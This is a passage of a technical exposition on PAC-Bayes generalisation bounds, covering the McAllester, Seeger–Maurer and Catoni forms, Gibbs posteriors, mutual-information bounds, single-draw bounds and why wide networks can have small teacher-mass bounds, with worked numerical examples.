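One remedy is to prove the bound for several values of t and take a union bound over them. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, five values, starting at 0.08 and each e times the last, cover every case in which the margin is below 1. This adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to K, and using the nearest value instead of the best one raises the margin by at most 13%. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point to two published extensions of McAllester's bound that mistakenly optimised t without correcting for the choice.

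### Three standard forms

The other standard bounds come from the same proof with a different function in the exponent. They differ in how much they tighten when the training error is low and in whether they have a parameter to set.

McAllester's form has no parameter. With the best current constants, it is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

McAllester's 1999 version of this bound had (5/2) ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n), and divided by 2n − 1 instead of 2n. At n = 10,000 examples, the newer term is 5.3 nats, down from 31.

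The Seeger–Maurer form measures the distance between the two error rates with the coin divergence kl instead of subtraction:

kl( r(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Its proof replaces tn(R(h) − r(h)) with n·kl(r(h), R(h)), so it needs an upper bound on the average of exp(n·kl(r(h), R(h))) over samples. Maurer shows that, among all losses between 0 and 1 with a given risk, the zero-one loss makes this average largest. For the zero-one loss, the unknown risk cancels, leaving a sum that depends only on n and lies between √n and 2√n for n ≥ 8. The rest of the proof is as before, except for a final step which uses the convexity of kl to show that the kl divergence between the posterior averages of r(h) and R(h) is at most the posterior average of kl(r(h), R(h)).

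Applying Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², to the Seeger–Maurer form gives McAllester's, so the Seeger–Maurer form is never looser. It is less convenient because the bound on R(Q) generally has to be found numerically. Hadiji (2024), in *Theoretical Principles of Deep Learning*, recommends Newton's method, starting from McAllester's value. When the training error is zero, the bound is R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−B), where B is the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer form. This is slightly less than B, so it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

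Catoni's form, from *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, needs a t > 0 fixed in advance:

R(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −t·r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − e^(−t) ).

Catoni's bound has no ln(2√n) term. Under the zero-one loss, a hypothesis with risk R misclassifies each of the n examples independently with probability R, so the average of exp(−t × number of mistakes) over samples is exactly (1 − R(1 − e^(−t)))ⁿ. Catoni's derivation divides the exponential by this average, so the ratio averages exactly 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so this step adds nothing to the bound.

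The table compares the resulting limits on the risk for 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 100 nats. The last row uses the best t for each column, chosen after the fact, so it would not be a valid guarantee.

| Form | Training error 0% | Training error 3% | Training error 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester | 7.4% | 10.4% | 47.4% |
| Seeger–Maurer | 1.1% | 6.2% | 47.3% |
| Catoni, t = 0.75 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 50.6% |
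| Catoni, best t in hindsight | 1.0% | 6.1% | 47.1% |

McAllester's form is nearly as tight as Seeger–Maurer when the error rate is close to one half, but far looser when it is low. Catoni's form is the tightest if t happens to suit the data, as 0.75 does at 3% error. The best t at 40% error would have been about 0.29, and at zero error the bound keeps tightening as t grows.

Catoni's bound can improve only slightly on the Seeger–Maurer bound. Pascal Germain and colleagues proved in 2009 that Catoni's bound with the best t equals the Seeger–Maurer bound with the ln(2√n) term removed. Catoni's bound can be worse by a larger amount, because a single t has to serve for every dataset. Foong and colleagues constructed a case with datasets of 30 examples, in which half the datasets gave a training error of 30% and a divergence of 1 nat, and the other half gave 40% and 50 nats. The Seeger–Maurer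 bound was lower on average than Catoni's with any single t.

It is not known whether the ln(2√n) term can be removed. If Q equals P, no learning has taken place, and the Seeger–Maurer bound is the Chernoff test-set bound plus this term. For the spam filter with 3% errors on 10,000 emails, the term raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3.4% to 3.7%. John Langford listed its removal as an open problem in 2002. Maurer's lower limit of √n implies that a proof without the term would need a completely different approach.

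### The class size splits into two parts

None of these formulas contains |H|. To find it, take a finite class and a uniform prior, so that P(h) = 1/|H| for every h. Then ln(Q(h)/P(h)) = ln|H| + ln Q(h), and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = ln|H| − entropy(Q).

Under a uniform prior, the divergence equals ln|H| minus the entropy of the posterior, so it is at most ln|H|. It reaches this maximum when the posterior is concentrated on one hypothesis and has zero entropy. If the posterior is spread evenly over m hypotheses, the divergence is ln(|H|/m), which depends only on the fraction of the class that the posterior covers.

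The older bounds are the case with no discount, where the posterior is a point mass that puts all its weight on one hypothesis. The divergence is then the complexity term of the Occam bound. Under a uniform prior, this term is the same for every hypothesis, so the best t does not depend on the data and can be fixed beforehand. Alquier shows that the bound proved above then reduces exactly to the square-root bound for a finite class.

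Suppose a class has 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, about a trillion, and 2³⁰ of them fit all 1,000 training examples. If the learner picks one of these, its posterior is a point mass and the divergence is 40 ln 2, or 27.7 nats. At δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) adds 7.1 nats, and the Seeger–Maurer bound on the risk is 3.4%. If the learner instead draws uniformly from all 2³⁰, the divergence is 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats, and the bound falls to 1.4%.

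For the point mass, the union bound is slightly tighter, at 3.1%, because it has no ln(2√n) term. It also bounds the risk of each of the 2³⁰ hypotheses separately, whereas the 1.4% bound limits only their average risk.

If the class grows to 2⁴⁰⁰ hypotheses, of which 2³⁹⁰ fit the data, the union bound rises to 28%, but the divergence of the uniform draw is still 6.9 nats and the PAC-Bayes bound is still 1.4%. The divergence is ln|H| minus the entropy of the draw, and both have grown by 360 ln 2. So a larger class weakens the PAC-Bayes bound only if a smaller fraction of its hypotheses fit the data.

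The PAC-Bayes bound for posterior sampling is large when the labels are random. If the labels are uniformly random over ten classes, any given hypothesis fits all n of them with probability 10⁻ⁿ. The prior mass of the consistent set is therefore 10⁻ⁿ on average, whatever the class or the prior, and by Markov's inequality it is very unlikely to be many times larger. The divergence is then about n ln 10 or more, so the Seeger–Maurer bound is at least about 1 − 1/10, or 90%, which is also the true risk. Unlike a bound for the whole class, this bound can be much smaller for true labels, because the prior mass of the consistent set depends on the labels.

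### Real-valued weights

For real-valued weights, ln|H| is infinite, but the difference between ln|H| and the posterior's entropy can still be finite. When we round each weight to a grid, each extra bit of precision raises ln|H| by ln 2 per weight. If the posterior is spread smoothly over many grid points, its entropy also rises by about ln 2 per weight, so the divergence, which is the difference between the two, hardly changes. As the grid becomes finer, the divergence converges to its value for the continuous distributions.

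Gaussian distributions give an explicit formula. Let the prior on d weights be centred on zero with standard deviation σ for each weight, and let the posterior be centred on a vector m with standard deviation s. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ).

The first term depends on how far the posterior's centre is from the prior's. The second depends on how precisely the posterior sets each weight, and it is zero if the posterior is as wide as the prior. It is 0.32 nats per weight if the posterior is half as wide, and 4.1 nats if it is a hundredth as wide, compared with 11.1 nats for a weight written out in 16 bits. So the number of parameters matters to the extent that the predictor's weights must be set precisely.

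McAllester uses this formula with both standard deviations equal to 1, so the divergence is ‖m‖²/2, which does not depend explicitly on d. He also derives a bound for dropout, where the prior and the posterior both switch off each weight with probability α, which multiplies the divergence by 1 − α. In both cases the randomness can raise r(Q), the training error measured with the noise or dropout switched on. A network with many weights may tolerate only a little noise on each, and then a wide posterior has a high training error.

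### The Gibbs posterior

Since the bound holds for every Q, the learner may as well choose the Q that minimises it. In Catoni's form, and in the simpler bound proved above, Q enters only through the sum tn·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), and a smaller sum gives a smaller bound. The algebra behind the change-of-measure inequality finds the minimum. Define

G(h) = P(h)·exp(−tn·r(h)) / Z,

where Z is now the average of exp(−tn·r(h)) over P. Then

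tn·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖G) − ln Z.

Only KL(Q‖G) depends on Q, and it is smallest, at zero, when Q = G. This distribution is the Gibbs posterior.

The Gibbs posterior takes its name from statistical physics, where a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Under the zero-one loss, the number of training mistakes, n·r(h), corresponds to the energy, and 1/t corresponds to the temperature. Each additional mistake multiplies a hypothesis's weight by e^(−t). At very high temperatures, mistakes hardly matter, so the Gibbs posterior is close to the prior. As the temperature falls to zero, all the weight moves to the hypotheses with the fewest mistakes. If some hypotheses make none, the limit is posterior sampling from the consistent set.

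At intermediate values of t, a large group of slightly worse hypotheses can outweigh a small group of perfect ones. In the class of 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, suppose that 2³⁶ make exactly five mistakes on the 1,000 examples and that the others outside the consistent set make far more. The five-mistake group is 64 times as large as the consistent set, but each member has e^(−5t) times the weight. At t = 1, the consistent set has 70% of the posterior. At t = 0.5, it has only 16%, and the five-mistake group has nearly all the rest. A posterior spread over a larger group has a lower divergence from the prior, which can offset the extra mistakes in the bound.

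The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the Gibbs posterior with t = 1 when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the observed data, because exp(−n·r(h)) is then the likelihood. *PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020) credits this result to Germain and colleagues. This loss has no upper limit, so the bounds above do not apply to it without further assumptions about how often very large losses occur.

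With two classes, the zero-one loss also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian who believes that chance flipped each label with probability η multiplies a hypothesis's weight by η/(1−η) for each mistake. This matches the Gibbs posterior with t = ln((1−η)/η). A belief in 3% label noise corresponds to t = 3.5. In the table above, the best t at 3% training error was only about 0.75, which corresponds to a belief that about 32% of the labels were wrong. At the same divergence, the t that gives the best guarantee therefore penalises mistakes much less than the t that matches the observed error rate.

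Alquier warns that t can affect the predictor as well as the bound. For a learner that minimises training error, t appears only in the proof, so a poor choice loosens the bound without changing the predictor. The Gibbs posterior itself depends on t, so if the bound is loose, the t that minimises it may give a poor predictor.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that the posterior that minimises the Seeger–Maurer bound is a Gibbs distribution, as it is for Catoni's bound, with a temperature that depends on the data. For a large network, nobody can compute Z because it averages over all settings of the weights. A common substitute is to minimise the bound over Gaussian posteriors only, using the divergence formula above. The bound still holds for these posteriors, but it may be larger than it would be for the Gibbs posterior.

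### The bound in expectation

A simpler result follows if we ask only about the average gap over all the training sets that the source could produce. The change-of-measure inequality gives tn(R(Q) − r(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln M for every sample. Averaging over samples, instead of applying Markov's inequality, gives

average gap ≤ t/8 + (average KL(Q‖P)) / (tn).

The average divergence is a fixed number that does not vary with the sample, so this time we may choose the best t without penalty. The result is

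average gap ≤ √( average KL(Q‖P) / (2n) ),

with no δ and no ln(2√n).

We can also choose the prior freely, even if we can't compute it, because the result describes the learning algorithm. The best choice is Q̄, the average of the posteriors over all samples. The average of KL(Q‖Q̄) is the mutual information I between the training set and the chosen hypothesis, which measures how much the hypothesis reveals about the training set. Any other prior P raises the average divergence to I + KL(Q̄‖P).

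Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved the resulting bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most √(I/(2n)). On a finite class,

I = entropy(Q̄) − average entropy(Q) ≤ ln|H|.

This has the same form as the earlier identity, with entropy(Q̄) in place of ln|H|. The difference can be large. An algorithm that returns the same hypothesis for every training set has I = 0, although its divergence from a uniform prior is ln|H|. If 2³⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ hypotheses fit each possible sample, though not necessarily the same ones each time, posterior sampling has a mutual information of at most 6.9 nats. It has less if the same hypotheses tend to fit different samples. With 1,000 examples, the average gap is then at most 5.9 percentage points. This is looser than the earlier 1.4% because a square-root bound does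 not use the fact that the training error is zero.

Xu and Raginsky built on *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), which studies the wider problem of an analyst who computes many estimates from one dataset and reports the most striking. In one example, the analyst measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene most correlated with weight loss. If no gene is truly more correlated than the others, each is equally likely to come top, and the choice carries ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, of information about the noise. The entropy discount also applies here, since choosing at random among the top 100 lowers the information to ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and lowers the limit on the bias by 37%. For independent Gaussian estimates, Russo and Zou prove that the limit is close to the true bias when the number of estimates is large. If one gene is truly far ahead of the rest,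 the analyst will select it in nearly every sample, so the choice carries little information and the reported correlation has little bias.

*Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives both Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound and Xu and Raginsky's mutual information bound from one inequality due to Tong Zhang. Anyone with the data and the posterior can evaluate a PAC-Bayes bound, but the mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution.

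For the Gibbs posterior, Xu and Raginsky report a bound on the average gap that doesn't depend on the class, which in the notation used here is t/2. At t = 0.1, the average gap is at most 5 percentage points for a class of any size, since a posterior this hot can't closely fit the noise in the sample. The class size does appear in bounds on the risk itself. With a uniform prior on a finite class and t = √(8 ln|H|/n), Alquier's bound on the average risk of the Gibbs posterior is the lowest risk in the class plus √(ln|H|/(2n)). That bound allows for the case in which only one hypothesis is good. When many hypotheses are nearly as good as the best, the same argument can compare the Gibbs posterior with a distribution spread over all of them, and the entropy of that distribution is again subtracted from ln|H|.

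## What can be guaranteed for one predictor drawn from the posterior?

The PAC-Bayes bounds so far limit the average risk over a posterior, not the risk of a single draw. For posterior sampling with zero training error, a short argument shows that high-risk draws are rare. The resulting bound resembles the finite-class bound, with ln(1/p̃) in place of ln|H|, where p̃ is the prior probability of drawing a predictor that agrees with the true labelling everywhere.

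### Guess and Check

Guess and Check is the simplest way to draw from the consistent set. The learner draws hypotheses independently from the prior and returns the first that makes no mistakes on the training set. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use it to analyse posterior sampling in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*.

The procedure samples the posterior exactly. Let p be the prior mass of the consistent set. Each guess passes the test with probability p, independently of earlier guesses. The first guess to pass is therefore a draw from the prior restricted to the consistent set, and the procedure returns each consistent hypothesis h with probability P(h)/p.

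Guess and Check takes 1/p guesses on average, where p is the prior probability that a hypothesis fits the data. If one hypothesis in a thousand fits, the search takes about a thousand guesses, which is easy. If the divergence ln(1/p) is 100 nats, it takes about 10⁴³, so for most networks Guess and Check is useful only as a description of the posterior. Whether ordinary training produces similar predictors is a separate, empirical question.

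### The teacher-mass bound

Suppose that the labels contain no noise and that the prior gives a positive probability p̃ to predictors that agree with the true labelling. Buzaglo and colleagues call the true labelling the teacher, so p̃ is the teacher mass.

A hypothesis is bad if its risk exceeds ε. As in the finite-class proof, a bad hypothesis is consistent with all n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The prior does not depend on the sample, so averaging this bound over the prior shows that the expected prior mass of hypotheses that are both bad and consistent is also at most e^(−εn).

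The hypotheses that match the teacher fit every sample, so the consistent set always has mass at least p̃. Posterior sampling picks a bad hypothesis with probability equal to the bad consistent mass divided by the whole consistent mass. Hence

probability of a bad draw ≤ e^(−εn) / p̃,

where the probability covers both the sample and the draw. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that

n ≥ ( ln(1/p̃) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

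examples are enough for a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. The number of bad hypotheses doesn't matter, because their total prior mass is at most 1 however many there are.

With a uniform prior on a finite class that contains the true labelling, p̃ is at least 1/|H|, so ln(1/p̃) is at most ln|H|. It is smaller than ln|H| if we count weight settings as hypotheses and many settings compute the true labelling. If 2²⁰ of 2⁴⁰ settings do, ln(1/p̃) is 13.9 nats, half of ln|H|. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the risk is then 1.7%, compared with 3.1% from the union bound. The value of p̃ for an actual network depends on its architecture.

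With 1,000 examples, the bound on the probability that the drawn predictor's risk exceeds a given level falls by a factor of e for each 0.1 percentage points added to that level. The probability of a risk above 3% is therefore at most one in ten million. Integrating these tail probabilities bounds the expected risk by (ln(1/p̃) + 1)/n, which is 1.5% here.

### A proof that counts guesses

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version. For p̃ below ½ and δ below ⅕, they require n to exceed (ln(1/p̃) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε, which gives a limit of 2.5% in the same example. Their proof shows what happens to the size of the class.

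The learner can be treated as writing down its list of guesses before seeing the data. With p̃ = 2⁻²⁰, there is at least a 97.5% chance that one of the first 3.9 million guesses matches the teacher. A matching guess passes any test, so Guess and Check returns either that guess or an earlier one. The learner is then choosing from only 3.9 million hypotheses that were fixed before it saw the data, so the finite-class bound applies, with the remaining 2.5% as its failure probability. This limits the error to 1.9%. The published formula is looser because it rounds up some small terms.

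Whether the original class has 2⁴⁰ or 2⁴⁰⁰ members makes no difference here, as long as p̃ stays the same. A rough estimate of the list's length is enough, since doubling the list adds only 0.69 nats.

A refined version of the theorem separates the probability of an unlucky list of guesses from the probability of unlucky data. The first probability enters the bound through the logarithm of a logarithm, so reducing it from 5% to one in a trillion adds just 4.4 nats.

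Someone who actually ran Guess and Check could use the number of guesses directly. If guess number T is the first to fit, Buzaglo and colleagues bound its risk by

( ln T + 2 ln ln(T+1) + ln(4/δ) ) / n.

This is the Occam bound, with each hypothesis described by its position in the list. It doesn't require p̃ to be known or even positive. For a learner that succeeds on its millionth guess with 1,000 examples, the limit is 2.3%.

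### Counting mistakes without independent data

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire derived the term ln(1/p̃) much earlier, without assuming that the examples are independent, in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (1994). They objected that the classical bounds cover even the worst consistent hypothesis, when a reasonable algorithm should find one closer to average, so they studied a learner that picks a consistent hypothesis at random.

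In their setting, objects arrive one at a time. The learner draws a hypothesis from those that fit all the labels so far, uses it to predict the next label, and then finds out the right answer. Let V(m) be the prior mass of the hypotheses that fit the first m labels, so V(0) = 1. The next label eliminates exactly the hypotheses that would have predicted it wrongly, which leaves V(m+1). The probability of a mistake is therefore the share of the surviving mass that the label eliminates:

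probability of a mistake = 1 − V(m+1)/V(m) ≤ ln V(m) − ln V(m+1).

The inequality holds because 1 − x is never more than ln(1/x). When we add up the right-hand sides over n predictions, all the intermediate terms cancel:

expected number of mistakes ≤ ln(1/V(n)) ≤ ln(1/p̃).

If half the surviving mass is wrong about a label, the learner has a 50% chance of making a mistake, and the label uses up 0.69 nats of the total. If 90% of the mass is wrong, the label uses up 2.3 nats. The surviving mass never falls below p̃, so this can happen only a limited number of times. With p̃ = 2⁻²⁰, the learner makes at most 13.9 mistakes on average, even on a sequence of a billion objects.

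This holds for any fixed sequence of objects. For example, a hospital's patients could change completely halfway through, as long as one noise-free rule labels all of them. But the bound limits only the total number of mistakes, so they could all come just after the change.

Haussler and colleagues mostly assume that nature draws the true labelling from the learner's own prior. The expected number of mistakes is then at most half the number of bits of information in the labels. For a uniform prior on 2⁴⁰ labellings, this gives a bound of 20 mistakes, compared with 27.7 for a fixed labelling. Under the same assumption, the random consistent hypothesis is at most twice as likely to make a mistake as the best possible predictor. They also allow for a wrong prior, and a fixed labelling is an extreme case of one.

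If the examples are independent, the probability of a mistake on the next one is the expected risk, so the expected risk averaged over training-set sizes from 0 to n−1 is at most ln(1/p̃)/n. In the running example this bound is 1.4%, close to the 1.5% from the direct argument.

### What an average leaves open

The standard PAC-Bayes bound also leads to ln(1/p̃). The divergence of posterior sampling from the prior is

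KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p) ≤ ln(1/p̃),

because the consistent set includes every hypothesis that matches the teacher. (Buzaglo and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, but their conclusion needs it in this direction.) With p̃ = 2⁻²⁰, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the Seeger–Maurer form limits the average risk over the posterior to 2.1%.

An average risk of 2.1% could mean that every predictor in the posterior has a risk of 2.1%, or that one in twenty has a risk of 42% and the rest have zero risk. Markov's inequality uses only the average, so it can't rule out the second case and guarantees only that at least 95% of the posterior has a risk below 42%. Using it to get from the average to a single draw multiplies the required number of examples by 1/δ, which is 20 here.

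The direct argument gives a much tighter bound. It applies Markov's inequality to the probability of a bad draw instead of to the average risk, which changes ln(1/δ) to 2 ln(1/δ) in the formula. With the same 95% confidence in the sample, at least 95% of the posterior then has a risk of at most 2.0%. The bound is tighter because it uses a fact that the average risk alone doesn't capture, which is that a predictor with a risk of 42% has a probability of less than 10⁻²³⁶ of fitting 1,000 examples.

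### Single-draw bounds

Single-draw PAC-Bayes bounds, also called "disintegrated" bounds, can be proved for other posteriors too. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit Catoni with the first ones, and Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) also credit Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) proved the general theorem in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*.

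The proof is even shorter than the one for averages. Take some measure F(h) of the gap for the drawn hypothesis, such as n·kl(r(h), R(h)), and consider

exp(F(h)) · P(h)/Q(h).

When we average this over draws from Q, the factor Q(h) cancels and leaves an average of exp(F) over the prior. The proof of the Seeger–Maurer form already showed that this is at most 2√n on average over samples. One use of Markov's inequality, on the sample and the draw together, gives

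kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1−δ. The only change on the right-hand side is that the log-ratio ln(Q(h)/P(h)) of the drawn hypothesis replaces its average, KL(Q‖P).

For posterior sampling, the log-ratio is ln(1/p) for every consistent hypothesis, so the bound is no looser for a single draw than for the average. In the earlier example with 2³⁰ consistent hypotheses out of 2⁴⁰, the 1.4% bound on their average risk also holds for a single random draw.

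With zero training error we can also remove the term ln(2√n). Let F(h) be −n ln(1−R(h)) if h is consistent and minus infinity otherwise. A hypothesis is consistent with probability (1−R(h))ⁿ, so the average of exp(F) is at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

R(h) ≤ ( ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ) ) / n,

which is 1.0% in the example. Since p is at least p̃, this implies the teacher-mass bound. It also covers noisy labels and priors that exclude the true labelling, provided that some prior mass fits the sample.

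A single-draw bound holds only for one rule for turning samples into posteriors, chosen in advance, rather than for all posteriors at once. This is because its proof applies Markov's inequality to a quantity that involves the posterior Q. A learner that tries ten rules and keeps the best result has to add ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for a union bound.

For most posteriors, the log-ratio also varies from draw to draw. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians of the same width, its standard deviation is √(2·KL(Q‖P)), or 100 nats for a divergence of 5,000. This adds little to the bound, but Viallard and colleagues found that the variation makes the bound hard to minimise during training. They replaced the log-ratio with a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and does not depend on the draw. The Rényi divergence is usually larger than the log-ratio, and their theorem has extra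 confidence terms, which come to about 0.002 for 5,000 examples at δ = 0.05.

### When the drawn predictor makes training mistakes

Buzaglo and colleagues extend Guess and Check to a teacher with risk ε*. The learner stops at the first guess with a training error of at most ε* + ε, and the theorem bounds that guess's risk by ε* + 2ε. This requires far more data than a perfect teacher does, because the sample-size formula divides by ε². With p̃ = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.05, about 125,000 examples are needed for a risk within two percentage points of the teacher's, compared with 1,250 for a risk of 2% when the teacher is perfect. The learner also has to know ε* to decide when to stop.

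The Gibbs posterior weights each predictor h in proportion to P(h)·exp(−tn·r(h)), so it allows training mistakes without a fixed cut-off. Most known bounds for it grow with t and do not depend on the labels. They are useful at high temperatures (small t), but become vacuous when t is well above 1, where a large network can fit random labels.

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proves a single-draw bound that depends on the data and can stay small at any temperature. The log-ratio of a drawn hypothesis h is −tn·r(h) − ln Z, where Z is the prior average of exp(−tn·r). Every hypothesis with a training error of at most r(h) + s contributes at least exp(−tn(r(h) + s)) to that average. Write V(s) for the total prior mass of these hypotheses. The log-ratio is then at most

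Λ = the smallest value, over all s, of tn·s + ln(1/V(s)),

and Λ can replace ln(Q(h)/P(h)) in the single-draw bound. What matters is therefore the prior volume of all the hypotheses whose training error is similar to h's or lower. They can be anywhere in the space of weights, and needn't resemble h.

In the earlier class of 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, 2³⁰ fit all 1,000 examples and 2³⁶ make exactly five mistakes. Suppose the learner draws one of the perfect hypotheses at t = 0.5. Counting only the perfect hypotheses (s = 0) gives a volume term of 6.9 nats. Including those with five mistakes (s = 0.005) improves the guarantee for the one drawn, because it reduces the volume term to 2.8 nats and adds only 2.5, so Λ is 5.3. The exact log-ratio is 5.1.

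At s = 1, every hypothesis is included and the volume term disappears, so Λ is never more than tn. This recovers the older high-temperature bounds. If the hypotheses with the lowest training error have positive prior mass V, Λ approaches ln(1/V) as the temperature falls to zero. For a uniform prior on a finite class with K such hypotheses, this limit is ln|H| − ln K. The ln K term is the same entropy reduction as before, but it now applies to a single draw.

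This result bears on the old idea that networks generalise well when training ends in a wide, flat region of low error. A standard objection is that rescaling the weights can make a flat region look sharp without changing the predictor. Maurer replies that any such change of coordinates also transforms the prior, so the region's prior mass stays the same. His bound supports flatness only for the region as a whole, and does not predict that a particular network in a wide region will outperform a particular one in a narrow region.

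Maurer considers handwritten digits, where 10,000 training examples can give a test error of 1%. At t = 10, his bound would be about the right size if the networks with a training error below 0.1% had a total prior mass of around e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That is not an excessive requirement, but the mass is too small to check by drawing networks at random, and Maurer concedes that the bound "seems incomputable". For random labels, he proves that the prior mass of low-error networks must be small and must shrink as the sample grows, even though such networks exist. He adds that the theory does not explain why a deterministic algorithm such as plain gradient descent should generalise.

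### Reading the volume from higher temperatures

A follow-up paper, *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025), uses an identity from statistical physics to estimate the log-ratio without measuring any volumes. Let β = tn, and let e(β) be the average training error of the Gibbs posterior at that value. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to β is e(β). Since −ln Z is zero at β = 0, it equals the area under the curve of e from 0 to β. For a drawn hypothesis with no training mistakes, the log-ratio equals this area.

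Two datasets can both reach a training error near zero and still have very different areas. With true labels, the error drops while the temperature is still high, which keeps the area small, whereas with random labels the error stays high until the temperature is very low. A small training error at high temperature is therefore evidence that the predictor drawn at low temperature will generalise. Under the zero-one loss, the area becomes ln(1/p) in the zero-temperature limit, so computing the area is also, in principle, a way to measure the consistent set without making 10⁴³ guesses.

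Maurer and colleagues tested the idea by training a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units to sort 8,000 images of handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They used gradient descent with added noise, which approximates the Gibbs posterior, and the amount of noise set the temperature. With true labels, the training error had already fallen from 50% to 17% at t = 0.06. With random labels, it fell to about 10% only at t = 8, where the bound correctly stayed above 50%.

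These computed bounds are not rigorous guarantees. The proofs require the distribution produced by noisy training to be very close to the true Gibbs posterior, which would take impractically small step sizes of around 10⁻⁷. The team instead assumed that the approximation distorts the log-ratio by the same factor for true and random labels. They chose the factor that brings the bound for random labels to 50%, the known error rate, and applied it to the true labels. The resulting bounds were correct and close to the test error in every case they tried, but the team only sketched a justification for the assumption, and only for Bayesian linear regression in the low-temperature limit.

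## Can a wider network have a bound no larger than a narrow one's?

The teacher-mass bound depends on p̃, the prior probability of drawing a predictor that matches the true labelling, not on the number of predictors. Widening a network greatly increases the number of weight settings, but it also increases the number that compute any given simple function. If both numbers grow by nearly the same factor, p̃ and the bound hardly change. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that this happens for networks whose weights take a limited number of values, provided that a narrow network could have produced the labels.

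### Uniform over settings, uneven over functions

A uniform prior over weights need not be uniform over functions. For example, if each of the weights a and b in abx is −1, 0 or 1, the nine weight settings give only three functions. Five settings give the zero function, two give x and two give −x, so a uniform draw of the weights picks the zero function with probability 5/9. With a third such weight, 19 of the 27 settings give the zero function.

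Buzaglo and colleagues use an imaginary description language to show how a bound can be independent of the size of the class. Each setting is a string of C bits that describes a predictor. A computer reads the string up to the first "END" marker and ignores the rest. The prior is uniform over all 2^C strings.

Suppose the true labelling has a description of 100 bits, including the marker. Every string that begins with those 100 bits computes the true labelling, so p̃ is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ln(1/p̃) is at most about 69 nats. Lengthening the strings from 1,000 bits to a million only adds padding, so these limits stay the same. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, posterior sampling has a risk of at most 7.2% at either length. The union bound over strings gives 70% at 1,000 bits and is vacuous at a million.

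Picking the single most probable parameter setting that fits the data, a common alternative to sampling, does not get this benefit. Every string here has the same prior probability, 2^(−C), so all the consistent strings tie, and the Occam bound for any one of them has a complexity term of C ln 2. Picking the most probable predictor instead, after adding up the probabilities of all the strings that compute it, would bring the term back down to 69 nats, but this requires knowing which strings are equivalent. Posterior sampling doesn't require this knowledge, because sampling strings already draws each consistent predictor in proportion to its total prior probability.

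Forbidding the padding removes the benefit. If the settings are instead all strings of at most C bits that end with the marker and don't contain it earlier, each equally probable, then each description appears only once. The number of descriptions grows exponentially with C, so ln(1/p̃) grows in proportion to C, assuming that different descriptions give different predictors. The learner can still express essentially the same predictors as before, but short descriptions no longer get extra probability.

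We therefore have to work out case by case how much a parametrisation favours simple functions. Buzaglo and colleagues also sampled linear models that multiply each input by a product of several weights, on a task where only one input mattered. Models with products of two or three weights generalised little better than those with single weights, but longer products helped significantly.

### How a wide network copies a narrow one

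In the theorem for networks, the teacher is a narrow network that produces the true labels, and the student is a wider network with the same number of layers. The student has d₀ inputs and d_l units in layer l, and the teacher's widths are starred, as in d*_l. Each parameter takes one of Q values, including zero (Q here is a number of levels, not a posterior), and the prior draws each parameter independently and uniformly from these values. The activation function must map zero to zero.

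The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the rest have no effect. In an ordinary network, let the first d*_l units of each layer be the copies. Each copy must have the teacher's bias, the teacher's weights from the copied units in the layer below, and zero weights from all the other units there. This fixes d*_l(d_(l−1) + 1) parameters in layer l. The parameters that feed the surplus units can take any value. Each fixed parameter comes out right with probability 1/Q, so

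−ln p̃ ≤ Σ d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1) ln Q,

where the sum runs over the layers.

This sum multiplies teacher widths by student widths, whereas the full parameter count multiplies student widths by each other. Deep networks can do better if each unit has a scale parameter that multiplies its summed input, much like the rescaling in batch normalisation. A surplus unit with zero scale and zero bias outputs zero, so the weights leading out of it no longer matter either. Layer l then fixes the d*_l d*_(l−1) weights between copies, plus the scale and bias of each of its d_l units:

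−ln p̃ ≤ Σ ( d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l ) ln Q,

with d*₀ = d₀. The student's width now enters only through the term 2d_l. The introduction to the paper gives this formula for fully connected networks without mentioning the scales, but the theorem proves it only for networks that have them.

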